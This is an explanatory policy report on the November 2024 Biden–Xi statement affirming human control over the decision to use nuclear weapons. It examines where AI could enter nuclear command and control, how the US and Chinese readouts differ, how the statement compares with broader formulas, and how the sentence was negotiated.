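# The November 2024 Biden–Xi statement on human control of nuclear launch decisions

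## How nuclear launch decisions are made and where AI could enter

On 16 November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The White House said afterwards that they had affirmed a need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and Beijing published its own version of the sentence. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2024), in *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons*, reported for Reuters that this would be the two countries' first such declaration. Donald Trump had won the US presidential election eleven days before the meeting and would succeed Biden on 20 January 2025.

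The one-sentence Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is one step in a longer procedure. Sensors detect a possible attack, officers assess whether it is real, advisers lay out the possible responses, and the leader decides. Officials then authenticate the order and transmit it to the forces, which carry it out. The people, procedures, sensors and communications involved are together called nuclear command and control. AI could enter at any step.

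### Who gives the order

In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. The National Security Council first put this in writing in 1948, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*, and later governments have kept to it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president may ask senior officers for advice but does not need their agreement, and neither they nor Congress can overrule the order. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch, not the chain of command. Officers must obey only legal orders, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

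China has published much less. In April 2026 its government told a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that command of its nuclear force is "highly centralized" and that the force carries out the orders of the Central Military Commission (quoted in Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026, *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*). Xi chairs the Commission, through which the top leadership commands the armed forces. The statement leaves unclear how the Commission would reach a decision and whether Xi could order a launch alone. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) found that most of what outsiders know about the Chinese system comes from secondary sources. One of them, a 2024 report for the China Aerospace Studies Institute in the United States, concluded that an order would "most likely" go straight from the Commission to the launch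 units, bypassing the joint command that runs conventional campaigns.

China has also pledged no first use, meaning it will never be the first to use nuclear weapons in a conflict. The United States has never made such a pledge, and its president could order a first strike. If China keeps its pledge, it would launch only after judging that a nuclear attack had happened or was on its way. Some outside observers question whether the pledge would hold in a war. According to Kristensen and colleagues, Chinese officials have said privately that China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack on its nuclear forces. The researchers nevertheless see little evidence that the government has departed from the policy.

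### Two arsenals, two speeds

Kristensen and colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists estimate that China has about 620 nuclear warheads. Kristensen and Korda (2026) give the same number for January 2026 in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The two estimates are not independent, because both men worked on both. They also estimate in the chapter that Russia and the United States together hold about 83 per cent of the world's 9,745 usable warheads and that Russia has perhaps 4,400, implying roughly 3,700 for the United States. The Pentagon expects China to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030, still only about a quarter of the current US stockpile, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

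The gap in readiness is even wider. According to SIPRI figures reported by the Pakistani newspaper The News, the United States has more than 1,700 warheads deployed, while Kristensen and Korda think China may have deployed up to 34. China stores nearly all the rest separately from the missiles, so troops would have to retrieve and mount them before a launch. Analysts describe six stages of alert for the Chinese force: everyday readiness, three grades of preparation, a preparatory order with exact timing, and the formal launch order from the Central Military Commission.

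China may be preparing to retaliate sooner. The Pentagon believes that it intends to adopt what Chinese sources call an "early warning counterstrike", launching after it detects an attack but before the incoming warheads land. As evidence, the Pentagon cites hundreds of new silos for quick-launch missiles, exercises, and early-warning satellites, of which China probably had five by early 2025. Kristensen and colleagues doubt this conclusion, arguing that China could want the same equipment only to disperse its forces in a crisis and protect them from a surprise attack. Whether China adopts this policy matters for the role of AI, because a country that launches on warning acts on sensor data before any warhead has exploded. If China launched because of a false warning, it would unintentionally break its no-first-use pledge.

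### Informing, recommending and deciding

AI could do three jobs in a launch procedure. It could supply information, such as by marking a radar track as a probable missile. It could recommend an option, such as by ranking possible responses. Or it could decide, setting off a launch that no person had chosen. A decision-support system does one or both of the first two jobs, by gathering, interpreting or ranking information and options for a person who then decides.

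US officials have most often called the safeguard they want a "human in the loop", meaning that a machine cannot complete an action until a person approves it. (With a human "on the loop", the machine goes ahead unless a supervisor stops it.) In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for any action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. On its face, this covers the information behind the decision as well as the decision itself. But Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, points out that it is unclear whether "the loop" includes the assessment of early-warning data or recommendations about targets.

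The Pentagon's rules for autonomous conventional weapons avoid the phrase "human in the loop" and call instead for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Michael Horowitz, a former defence official who worked on the rules, has argued that "loop" wrongly suggests constant human oversight of a weapon from launch to impact. As Saalman notes, US officials speak of human judgement for conventional weapons and human control for nuclear ones. Neither government defined "human control" in Lima, so they may not both have taken it to mean a human in the loop.

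### From detection to launch

**Detection.** US early-warning radars and satellites are already semi-automated. Machines detect and track possible missiles, and human operators interpret the data (Agahi 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*). AI at this step supplies information. In 2024 the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to reduce the number of false missile tracks that reach the US Space Force. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. Other programs could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or flag odd readings that point to a broken sensor. Flagging broken sensors would be useful because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. China is building up its own network of radars and warning satellites, and Saalman expects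 AI to help its forces sift the data faster.

**Assessment** means deciding whether the country is under attack, not just whether an object is a missile, and sensor data may not be enough to decide this. In November 1979, a training tape ended up in a working US warning computer and caused a false alarm. Lin argues that an AI system combining all the warning data would almost certainly have reported a real attack, because a realistic training tape contains the same data that a real attack would produce. Someone had to look outside the sensor data to recognise the mistake.

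The Pentagon still wants AI for assessment. In *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a call for proposals with a September 2026 deadline, the Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for software that would combine radar, satellite imagery, video and classified intelligence reports into alerts about space and missile threats, each with a confidence score. The software should produce results within five seconds of receiving the data, and ideally within two. The alerts should suit an analyst in the loop, a human on the loop or a fully automated process. The call is for a general warning tool, not a nuclear command system, but Agahi counts the project among the ways AI could enter nuclear early warning.

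**Advice.** If a warning looks serious, the president joins an emergency conference. The defense secretary and senior officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, give their assessment and explain the options. Planners have written many of these options in advance. A military aide who stays close to the president carries a satchel, the "football", which reportedly contains a book of war plans. If time allows, the president can ask US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for the nuclear forces, to draw up another option.

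AI could therefore influence the advice years before a crisis, while planners are writing the book. Lin gives the example of working out the best flight path for a cruise missile. AI could also recommend options during a crisis, and the US military is interested in such tools. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, reported on one that uses AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. People tend to defer to a computer's conclusions, so a recommendation can strongly influence the outcome even when a person makes the final decision.

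**Decision.** A missile from Russian territory could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine closer to shore in perhaps half that. If the president wants to launch before the missiles arrive, everything from detection to launch has to fit into that time. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that this leaves the president less than ten minutes to take in the information, review the options and choose. The president can also wait, because bombers can take off early and missiles on submarines might survive an attack. The Lima statement names this decision step, and Lin knows of no serious proposal to hand it to a computer.

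**Authentication and transmission.** The president next proves his or her identity to officers at the Pentagon with codes from a card called the "biscuit". These codes do not test whether the order is wise. The order then goes to the Pentagon and STRATCOM, and from there to the forces. AI can help protect these communications from intruders. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) mentions cybersecurity for nuclear command systems as an area where the Pentagon is still making progress with AI. Chinese official publications offer more principles than operational detail, so outsiders can only guess at China's equivalent steps.

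**Execution.** A launch order passes down a chain of people, who are also supposed to prevent a launch if no valid order has come. Lin knows of no system in which a leader presses a button that ignites the rocket engines. AI has more modest uses at this stage, such as predicting when a missile part will fail so that technicians can replace it in time. It can also be used in the weapon itself. Saalman lists precision guidance among the AI-related functions of China's DF-26, a missile that can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead.

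### How much AI is already there

Both governments keep their command systems secret, and published accounts differ somewhat. Kristensen and Korda write that the main uses of AI are assumed to be maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, not launch authority, targeting or advice in a crisis. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), Isabelle Williams includes targeting and decision support among the uses already spreading through the nuclear enterprise, but the wars she mentions as examples, in Ukraine and Iran, are conventional. Lin wrote in 2025 that the public did not know how any particular country used AI for any particular purpose in nuclear command.

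The more cautious account seems better supported for the United States. Scharre and Depp judge that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. But General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, told Congress in March 2025 that his command would use AI to speed up human decisions, so part of the restraint may be temporary. There is too little public evidence about Chinese practice for even a rough estimate.

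### Arms control and risk reduction

Arms control means agreed limits on the number, type or deployment of weapons. For example, the New START treaty capped US and Russian strategic warheads until it expired in February 2026. Nuclear risk reduction has the narrower aim of avoiding nuclear use through mistake or miscalculation, without changing the number of weapons.

Many such measures are confidence-building measures, or voluntary, non-binding steps, such as a hotline or a notification, that make rivals more transparent to each other. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) distinguish them from traditional arms control because they rely on transparency and cooperation instead of agreed limits. China took such a step in September 2024, two months before the Lima meeting, when it notified the United States before test-launching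 an intercontinental missile.

The Lima statement falls under risk reduction, since it limited neither side's weapons. Compliance would also be much harder to check than with a warhead limit. Satellites can photograph missile silos and submarines under construction, but, as Lin observes, nobody can tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code it runs.

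## What the two governments published in Lima

Each government published its own readout of the Lima meeting, a summary that the other side does not sign, and both readouts contain the sentence on nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi did not sign a joint document, and reporters did not hear either leader say the sentence. In front of the cameras, Biden mentioned that experts from the two countries had discussed AI risks and safety, but he said nothing about nuclear weapons (Biden, 2024, *Remarks in a Meeting With President Xi Jinping of China*). Xi did not mention AI or nuclear weapons.

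The two governments published separate accounts of the Lima meeting, with no joint text on human control of nuclear launch decisions. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden’s Meeting* (2024), Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the point would be "stated as an agreement in our readout", but the readout used the verb "affirmed" and did not call the point an agreement. China's Foreign Ministry listed it among the "common understandings" the meeting had produced. The two countries have issued joint texts on other occasions. Both governments' accounts of Lima refer to the three joint communiqués of 1972, 1979 and 1982, which set out the countries' positions on Taiwan and other matters in wording both sides had approved.

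### Legal and political status

The statement is a political commitment and creates no legal duty. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* describes the Lima outcome as a "nonbinding consensus". Under international law, an unsigned statement can still be binding if the governments meant it to be, but nothing in the wording suggests that they did. A binding deal was also unlikely. Before Biden and Xi's previous summit, in November 2023, Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) reported no sign that either country would accept a binding limit on its freedom to use AI. US law arguably prevents a president from accepting such a limit without Congress.

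If one government broke the commitment, the other could only accuse it of going back on its word. The statement also did not bind Biden's successor. Sullivan answered "No, obviously not" when a reporter asked whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry it out.

### Three versions of the AI passage

Readouts are selective, and each government left out a remark by Biden on Taiwan that the other included. Chinese officials recorded him as saying that the United States does not support independence for the island, and the White House recorded his call for an end to "destabilizing" Chinese military activity around it.

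The two governments' accounts are much closer on AI. The AI passage in the White House readout matches the one in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) almost phrase for phrase and in the same order. A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs issued the overview on 17 November. Officials had probably agreed on the whole passage in advance, not only the nuclear sentence. But the official Chinese-language readout, which the state news agency Xinhua published under the bylines of its reporters Han and Yang, has a shorter version.

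| Point | White House readout | Spokesperson's overview | Xinhua readout in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI and support for each other's UN resolutions | Included | Included | Included |
| Dealing with AI risks and making AI safer | Included | Included | Left out |
| International cooperation and AI for good | Included | Included | Included |
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Separate sentence | First half of a sentence | Last clause of a sentence on AI governance |
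| Prudent development of military AI | Separate sentence | Second half of the nuclear sentence | Left out |

The passage in the Xinhua readout is one long sentence about AI governance that ends with 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定, literally "should maintain control by humans of the decision on nuclear weapons use". The Chinese grammar also allows the reading that the two countries should uphold a decision to let humans control nuclear use, but the Chinese government's English translations rule that out.

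Those translations use a different verb. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, puts the nuclear clause in a separate sentence, in which the presidents "stressed the need" for human control. *Xi meets Biden in Lima* (2024), the Ministry of Commerce's copy of Xinhua's English report, has the same phrase. Both omit the points on AI risk and military AI. Every English version refers to human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", and the Chinese text has the equivalent.

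It is hard to tell why the Chinese readout is shorter. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, noted earlier reports that Washington had pushed a reluctant Beijing towards the agreement, and suggested that this might explain why the line came in the last sentence of the readout's main body. But the line's position is weak evidence of reluctance, because the readout gives Xi's remarks first, then Biden's, and leaves everything the two leaders agreed on to the end. That includes seven guiding principles for the relationship, which Chinese officials had no reason to play down.

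The sentence on military AI that Xinhua left out resembles China's own language, so its absence does not show that China objected to it either. In a paper on military AI for the United Nations, *中国根据联大第 79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, China recalled a 2023 initiative in which it had urged all countries, and major powers especially, to take a "prudent and responsible" (慎重负责) attitude to the technology. The spokesperson's overview of Lima has almost the same words. Xinhua may have cut the passage only to save space. Still, anyone who read only the Xinhua text would take the nuclear clause as a point about AI governance, and would not learn that the leaders had also urged caution about military AI in general.

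### The sentence word by word

"Affirmed" is a routine verb in diplomacy. In the same readout, the White House wrote that the leaders "affirmed" the need to keep military channels open and that the two sides "affirmed" the importance of police cooperation against drugs. Leaders who affirm a need endorse a view but do not promise to act. "Stressed", the verb in the Chinese government's English translations, is more emphatic but is not a promise either.

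**"Need"** does not specify who has to do what. The sentence does not refer to American or Chinese weapons in particular, so it could express a principle for every nuclear-armed state. It could also be a bilateral understanding. Sun, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, treats it that way in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026), and wants the two countries to encourage Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle.

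"Maintain" and the Chinese verb, 维持, imply that humans already control the decision in both countries. Neither government therefore had to admit to a problem or change an existing system.

**"Human control"** is the vaguest part of the sentence. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) reports that governments had not agreed on what it means, or on how it differs from "meaningful human control" or a human in the loop. The sentence does not identify the human, who could be a president, a duty officer or the engineer who set a system's rules. It is also unclear whether that person must be in control at the moment of launch, or how well they must understand the information on the screen.

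Britain was more specific in its 2022 defence AI strategy, where it promised to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons "at all times" (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*). This wording specifies both who must be in control and when. But more precise language is not always easier to agree on. Russia opposes putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them.

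The Lima statement requires human control only over **"the decision to use"** nuclear weapons, whereas in its paper for the United Nations, China wanted humans to control "relevant weapons systems" (相关武器系统). The statement does not mention decisions to raise the alert level or the decision to stop using nuclear weapons, which the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review included. On a literal reading, software could order Chinese troops to mount stored warheads on missiles, or send US bombers into the air, without contradicting the statement.

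The sentence also does not mention AI, so read alone, it applies to any machine, including a simple circuit that fires a missile when a sensor trips. The sentences around it connect it to AI, as does Sullivan, who called it a statement about "the intersection of artificial intelligence and nuclear doctrine".

Later writers often add AI when they paraphrase the statement, and some widen the commitment. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) describes it as a statement on "keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions". Taken literally, this would stop a president from consulting an AI system before deciding, which the Lima wording allows. In a photo caption, the Arms Control Association says the leaders agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or executing a launch, but the Lima sentence does not mention execution. Sun writes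 that the two presidents wanted nuclear weapons to be "always under human control", which extends the principle from one decision to the weapons themselves. Mennesson and Harjani (2025) stay closer to the original in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writing that humans rather than AI should be responsible for decisions.

### What is missing

The sentence does not define human control or ban any particular technology. Each country can still use AI in its warning systems, communications and planning. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and argues that the two governments should look for specific limits that both can accept.

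The readouts also do not describe any way to verify compliance. Inspectors would have little to check anyway, because the governments did not say which systems or procedures would satisfy the principle.

Neither government announced a date for a meeting on AI and nuclear weapons or named officials to work out what the sentence meant. The White House readout has only a general call to keep using "diplomatic, military, law enforcement, commercial, and financial channels", and China's has a similar line about keeping up communication. In July 2026, the Arms Control Association's fact sheet still recorded no agreed definitions, constraints or guidelines for the use of AI tools in nuclear operations.

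### Two broader formulas

France, the United Kingdom and the United States had already made a more demanding commitment in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to keep "human control and involvement" in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use.

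"Informing" extends the promise to the warning, assessment and advice that come before a decision, and "executing" extends it to the transmission of the order and the launch. The three governments also used a stronger verb, writing "we will maintain", where Biden and Xi only affirmed a need. They separately said that they continued to set up procedures giving leaders enough time in a crisis to gather information and consider what to do. The Lima texts contain nothing similar, although a president who has only minutes to decide may have only nominal control.

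The 2022 formula also has a gap, because each government can decide for itself which actions are "critical". A government might argue that using software to filter radar data is not. The paper is also not a treaty. The three governments presented the promise as consistent with their "long-standing policy", so they too were describing what they believed they already did.

Two months before Lima, similar wording appeared in the Blueprint for Action from the Seoul summit of REAIM (2024), an international forum on responsible military AI. Sixty-one states supported this "declarative document", according to *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China was not among them, as AFP reported in Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). The Blueprint is not a ban, although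 the headline calls it one. It repeats the 2022 language on informing and executing decisions, but replaces "we will" with "it is especially crucial". It also adds that the principle does not weaken the ultimate goal of a world without nuclear weapons.

The Seoul wording covers as many steps as the 2022 formula but, like the Lima statement, contains no first-person commitment. Washington already knew that other states found the broader language hard to accept, because it had removed the same phrase from its own declaration on military AI in 2023 to get them to sign, according to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*.

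### Four test cases

The Lima sentence clearly rules out a computer starting a nuclear attack when no person has ordered one or switched on a system to carry one out. It does not clearly rule out any of the four other uses of AI described below.

If an AI system reported incoming missiles and recommended retaliation, a president could accept the report without question and order a launch. The Biden–Xi statement does not rule this out, even if the warning was false, because a human would have made the decision. Ruling it out would require a stricter reading of "control" than either government gave in public, one in which approving a machine's conclusion does not count.

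The 2022 formula does apply to this case, because the warning is critical to informing the decision, and so does the older idea of a human in the loop. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”*, that idea has historically meant in practice that a person verifies and analyses the information the command system provides. If nobody checked the warning before it reached the president, the procedure would fail that test but still satisfy the Lima statement.

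A president could order a nuclear strike but leave the choice of targets to software. The sentence may rule this out, depending on whether choosing targets is part of "the decision to use" nuclear weapons. If the president selects a plan to hit a group of missile bases and software only assigns a warhead to each, a person has made the important choices. But if the software can choose between a missile base and a city, it makes a large part of the decision.

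The 2022 formula covers both versions if assigning targets counts as a critical action in executing the order. The Pentagon's 2012 definition, as the Arms Control Association quotes it, is stricter. Under that definition, a human is in the loop when a weapon needs "human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets". Software that chose the targets alone would not meet this definition. But the Pentagon wrote it for autonomous weapons in general, and neither government adopted it in Lima.

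**A retaliation system that a human switches on in advance.** During a crisis, a leader could activate a system that launches missiles if its sensors detect nuclear explosions and it loses contact with the capital. The sentence may also rule this out. A government could argue that the leader made the decision by switching the system on. Its critics could answer that the leader only authorised a possible launch and the machine later decided the conditions had been met. The critics' reading seems more natural, since such a system exists to launch when nobody is left to decide. But the sentence does not specify when the human must be in control, so a government that wanted the system could defend it.

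The defence would be much harder to make under the 2022 formula, because the machine would both judge whether an attack had happened and carry out the response, with no human involved in either. Britain's "at all times" wording would make it harder still.

Suppose that in a war over Taiwan, one side's AI-controlled drones use conventional weapons to destroy a bunker from which the other side commands its nuclear forces. The Lima statement does not rule this out, because the attacker has not used nuclear weapons. The victim might still conclude that a nuclear attack was coming, or that it had to launch its own nuclear weapons before it lost the ability to give orders. If its leader then chose to launch, both sides would have acted consistently with the statement.

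The 2022 formula would not forbid such an attack either, because it also concerns only decisions about nuclear weapons. The closest the Lima texts come to a limit is the line about developing military AI in a prudent and responsible way, but it is too general to forbid the attack. That line appears in the White House readout and the spokesperson's overview but not in Xinhua's.

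## How the sentence was negotiated and why it is so short

The United States had wanted a broader promise than the Lima sentence. From early 2023, its officials promoted the 2022 formula on human involvement in informing and executing nuclear decisions, or something close to it. After about a year of negotiation, the United States and China agreed on a sentence that covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

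### The clause that Washington dropped

In February 2023, at a conference on military AI in The Hague, the State Department published a political declaration, a non-binding list of principles that it hoped other governments would endorse. One principle called on all states to adopt the promise that the United States, Britain and France had made in 2022. It began "States should maintain human control and involvement", according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*, and the rest followed the 2022 wording.

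That June, Sullivan (2023), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan for the Arms Control Association*, made a proposal with China and Russia in mind. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would start by notifying one another of missile launches. He said this could build momentum for further measures, and the first he listed was keeping a human in the loop for "command, control, and employment of nuclear weapons". He also said that China had declined to disclose the size of its nuclear forces or to give launch notifications, and that he had not yet seen it willing to keep nuclear stability separate from its other disputes with Washington.

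Washington removed the nuclear clause from the political declaration before the end of 2023. Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, was still promoting the clause on the sidelines of that year's UN General Assembly, according to VOA, the US government's broadcaster. But AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) includes no nuclear clause among the measures it summarises from the final version of 9 November. Jenkins told the UN four days later that many governments had welcomed the clause, but consultations had shown that AI and nuclear weapons were "an area that requires much more discussion". She said Washington had removed it so that it would not become "a stumbling block for States to endorse".

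Jenkins did not name the governments that had objected, and Lawfare found it unclear who they were or exactly what had troubled them. By mid-November, 45 other countries had endorsed the declaration, according to Breaking Defense. China had not, even though the clause had been dropped.

### Woodside: talks about AI, but no nuclear sentence

A few days before Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, the South China Morning Post reported that they were about to renounce AI in autonomous weapons and in the control of nuclear warheads (Patrick, Magnier and Wang, *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*). The story relied on two unnamed sources, and no such pledge followed. The leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through government talks, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*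 (2023). The Chinese statement was even vaguer. It only listed AI among the subjects, such as counter-narcotics, on which the governments should cooperate (Huang, Kardon and Sheehan, *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting*, 2023).

The New York Times, as quoted by Lawfare, reported that the summit had set up no formal discussions on AI in nuclear command. Biden's aides said instead that Sullivan would keep talking with Wang Yi, China's top foreign policy official, and the two men met several times over the following year. The nuclear question was left to this smaller channel, which stayed open when a more formal one closed.

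The governments also wanted different things from the AI talks. Before the summit, the China newsletter writer Bill Bishop wrote that Beijing hoped to use a new AI channel "to complain about tech controls" (quoted in Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks*). The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and Chinese officials wanted those restrictions lifted.

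### One day in Geneva

In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, said publicly that the United States had made a "clear and strong commitment" that humans had total control over its nuclear weapons. He said it would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia (Asia Financial's *US Asks China to Declare AI Will Never Control Its Nuclear Arms*).

The AI talks agreed at Woodside took place on 14 May in a Geneva hotel. About nine officials from each side met for seven hours, according to a Bloomberg report in The Japan Times (2024). Beforehand, US officials told Han (2024), in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’*, that the two sides would discuss how each defined "risk" and "safety", and that nobody expected a joint statement. *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (Watson, 2024) lists US officials from the White House and the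 State and Commerce departments, and Chinese officials from five ministries and agencies and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither list included a defence ministry or the armed forces, so the Geneva meeting was unlikely to work out the details of nuclear command.

Both governments called the talks constructive but also criticized each other. The Americans had raised China's "misuse" of AI, and the Chinese had protested against US "restrictions and pressure" (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*). Four people who attended later told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation had dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026).

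Reports conflict on whether the US and Chinese delegations discussed nuclear weapons at Geneva. Bloomberg wrote that both sides stressed a shared desire to prevent a computer-triggered nuclear war. In June, Tarun Chhabra, the White House official who had co-led the US delegation, told a conference that Washington wanted every country to keep autonomous systems away from launch decisions. The Washington Times (2024) reported that he added that China did not agree. It also wrote that Beijing had used the Geneva talks to reject limits on AI in its nuclear forces. But VOV World, a Vietnamese broadcaster, reported after the Lima meeting that the Geneva talks "are not believed to have touched on" nuclear decisions.

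The subject probably did come up, since Chhabra was in the room and VOV World did not say whose belief it was reporting. What China refused is less certain, because The Washington Times quoted Chhabra directly on the American position but only paraphrased him on China's. Chinese officials could also have shared the fear of an accidental war, as Bloomberg reported, but declined to sign American wording about it.

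### The suspended talks and the missing second round

The two governments had a separate channel for arms control talks but had used it only once in recent years, on 6 November 2023. In January 2024 a White House official urged Beijing to respond to "some of our more substantive ideas on risk reduction", according to AFP's *China says halted nuclear arms talks with US over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024). On 17 July, China said it would "hold off" on another round of talks.

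Lin Jian, a spokesperson for the Chinese Foreign Ministry, blamed US arms sales to Taiwan. In June alone, the United States had announced possible sales of $300 million in spare parts for F-16 fighters and $360 million in drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area before attacking. Lin said China would keep communicating about arms control if the United States respected its "core interests" (Liang, 2024, *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*). Sullivan had complained about this linkage a year earlier.

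The suspension did not cover AI. Sullivan met Wang in Beijing on 27 and 28 August, and they agreed to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time", according to the Chinese readout in Pekingnology's *Readouts of Wang Yi*. Sullivan referred only to "work towards" another round (*Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference*, 2024). A September 2026 column in Jewish World Review described a "two-year halt" in official talks on AI safety, so the second round apparently never took place under Biden.

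A Chinese reporter asked Sullivan in Beijing what the administration still hoped to achieve before January. Sullivan named counter-narcotics and military communications but not a statement on nuclear weapons, either because he did not expect one or because he preferred not to publicize it.

Sullivan and Wang, or people working for them, probably negotiated the Lima sentence. Their channel had the assignment from Woodside, the arms control talks had stopped, and the AI talks had not resumed. Using this channel may also have kept the dispute over Taiwan from blocking the sentence, because Beijing could agree to the wording without appearing to restart the arms control talks.

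### Sullivan's later account

Sullivan gave the fullest description of the negotiation after he left office, in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026). He wrote that it took more than a year, though he conceded that the sentence might look like "diplomatic low-hanging fruit" because hardly anyone would argue for giving AI control of nuclear weapons. He gave two reasons for the difficulty. Chinese officials were "inherently sceptical" of American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so bilateral talks on the subject would "open daylight" between Moscow and Beijing.

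A month later, Sullivan said in the PBS interview *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S* (2026) that the agreement had taken "nearly a year". The two figures differ only slightly. The agreement took more than a year if counted from the American efforts before Woodside, and a little less than a year if counted from the start of the Sullivan–Wang discussions afterwards.

In May 2026 he told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese "naturally" see a trap in any American initiative that would restrict a capability. He thought Xi and Wang had accepted the need to cooperate on AI, but felt much less urgency than the Americans and saw it as something that would "play out over time".

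This is one side's account, and Sullivan has an interest in making the result look hard-won. He can report directly on how long the talks lasted and what Chinese officials told him, but he is interpreting their motives. His account of their distrust has some support from others. The participants in Geneva described a similar attitude, and Kurt Campbell, then deputy secretary of state, said in June 2024 that China was reluctant to discuss anything that implied limits on its nuclear build-up. Campbell thought AI might be an exception, because both countries understood some of the dangers it posed to nuclear command.

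### Why it is so short

The Lima text is minimal in both scope and detail. Most proposed explanations account for one better than the other.

#### Russia and distrust of Washington

Sullivan's remark about daylight between Beijing and Moscow explains why China hesitated, but it does not directly explain the wording. By his account, the talks themselves would separate the two governments, whatever the length of the text. Chinese diplomats may also have wanted a brief text to limit the damage to relations with Moscow, but this is an inference. It is plausible because a short sentence contained fewer of the undefined terms that Russia objects to.

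Other evidence also suggested that China and Russia were taking similar positions. When China suspended the arms control talks, a State Department spokesperson said it had "chosen to follow Russia's lead" in refusing such talks during other disputes (AFP's *US regrets China decision to suspend arms talks* (2024)). But their difference over AI may have been more tactical than substantive. An analyst quoted in GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* suggested that Moscow might be withholding a commitment as leverage in wider bargaining with Washington, not because it wanted AI to launch weapons. In its report to the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, Russia said that human judgement plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear affairs, according to the Arms Control Association. If that was already Russian policy in 2024, China could accept a simple principle of human control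 without contradicting its partner.

More testimony supports distrust of the United States as an explanation, and it could explain both kinds of brevity. Officials who suspect a trap will want a shorter text because it leaves less room for hidden restrictions. After the Woodside summit, Lawfare suggested that "reactive devaluation" might also have played a part, meaning that people value a proposal less because an adversary made it. Washington had already promised to keep humans in the loop, so it was offering no new restraint in return. Reactive devaluation is a general finding about negotiators, though, and nobody has shown that it influenced these ones.

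China refused at first, as would be expected from distrust alone. The narrow sentence may have been easier to accept because it was close to what Chinese diplomats were already saying. In March 2024, China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, had called on countries to keep "relevant weapon systems" under human control. Two China analysts at the consultancy Eurasia Group told GZERO Media they thought Beijing and Washington agreed on the norm.

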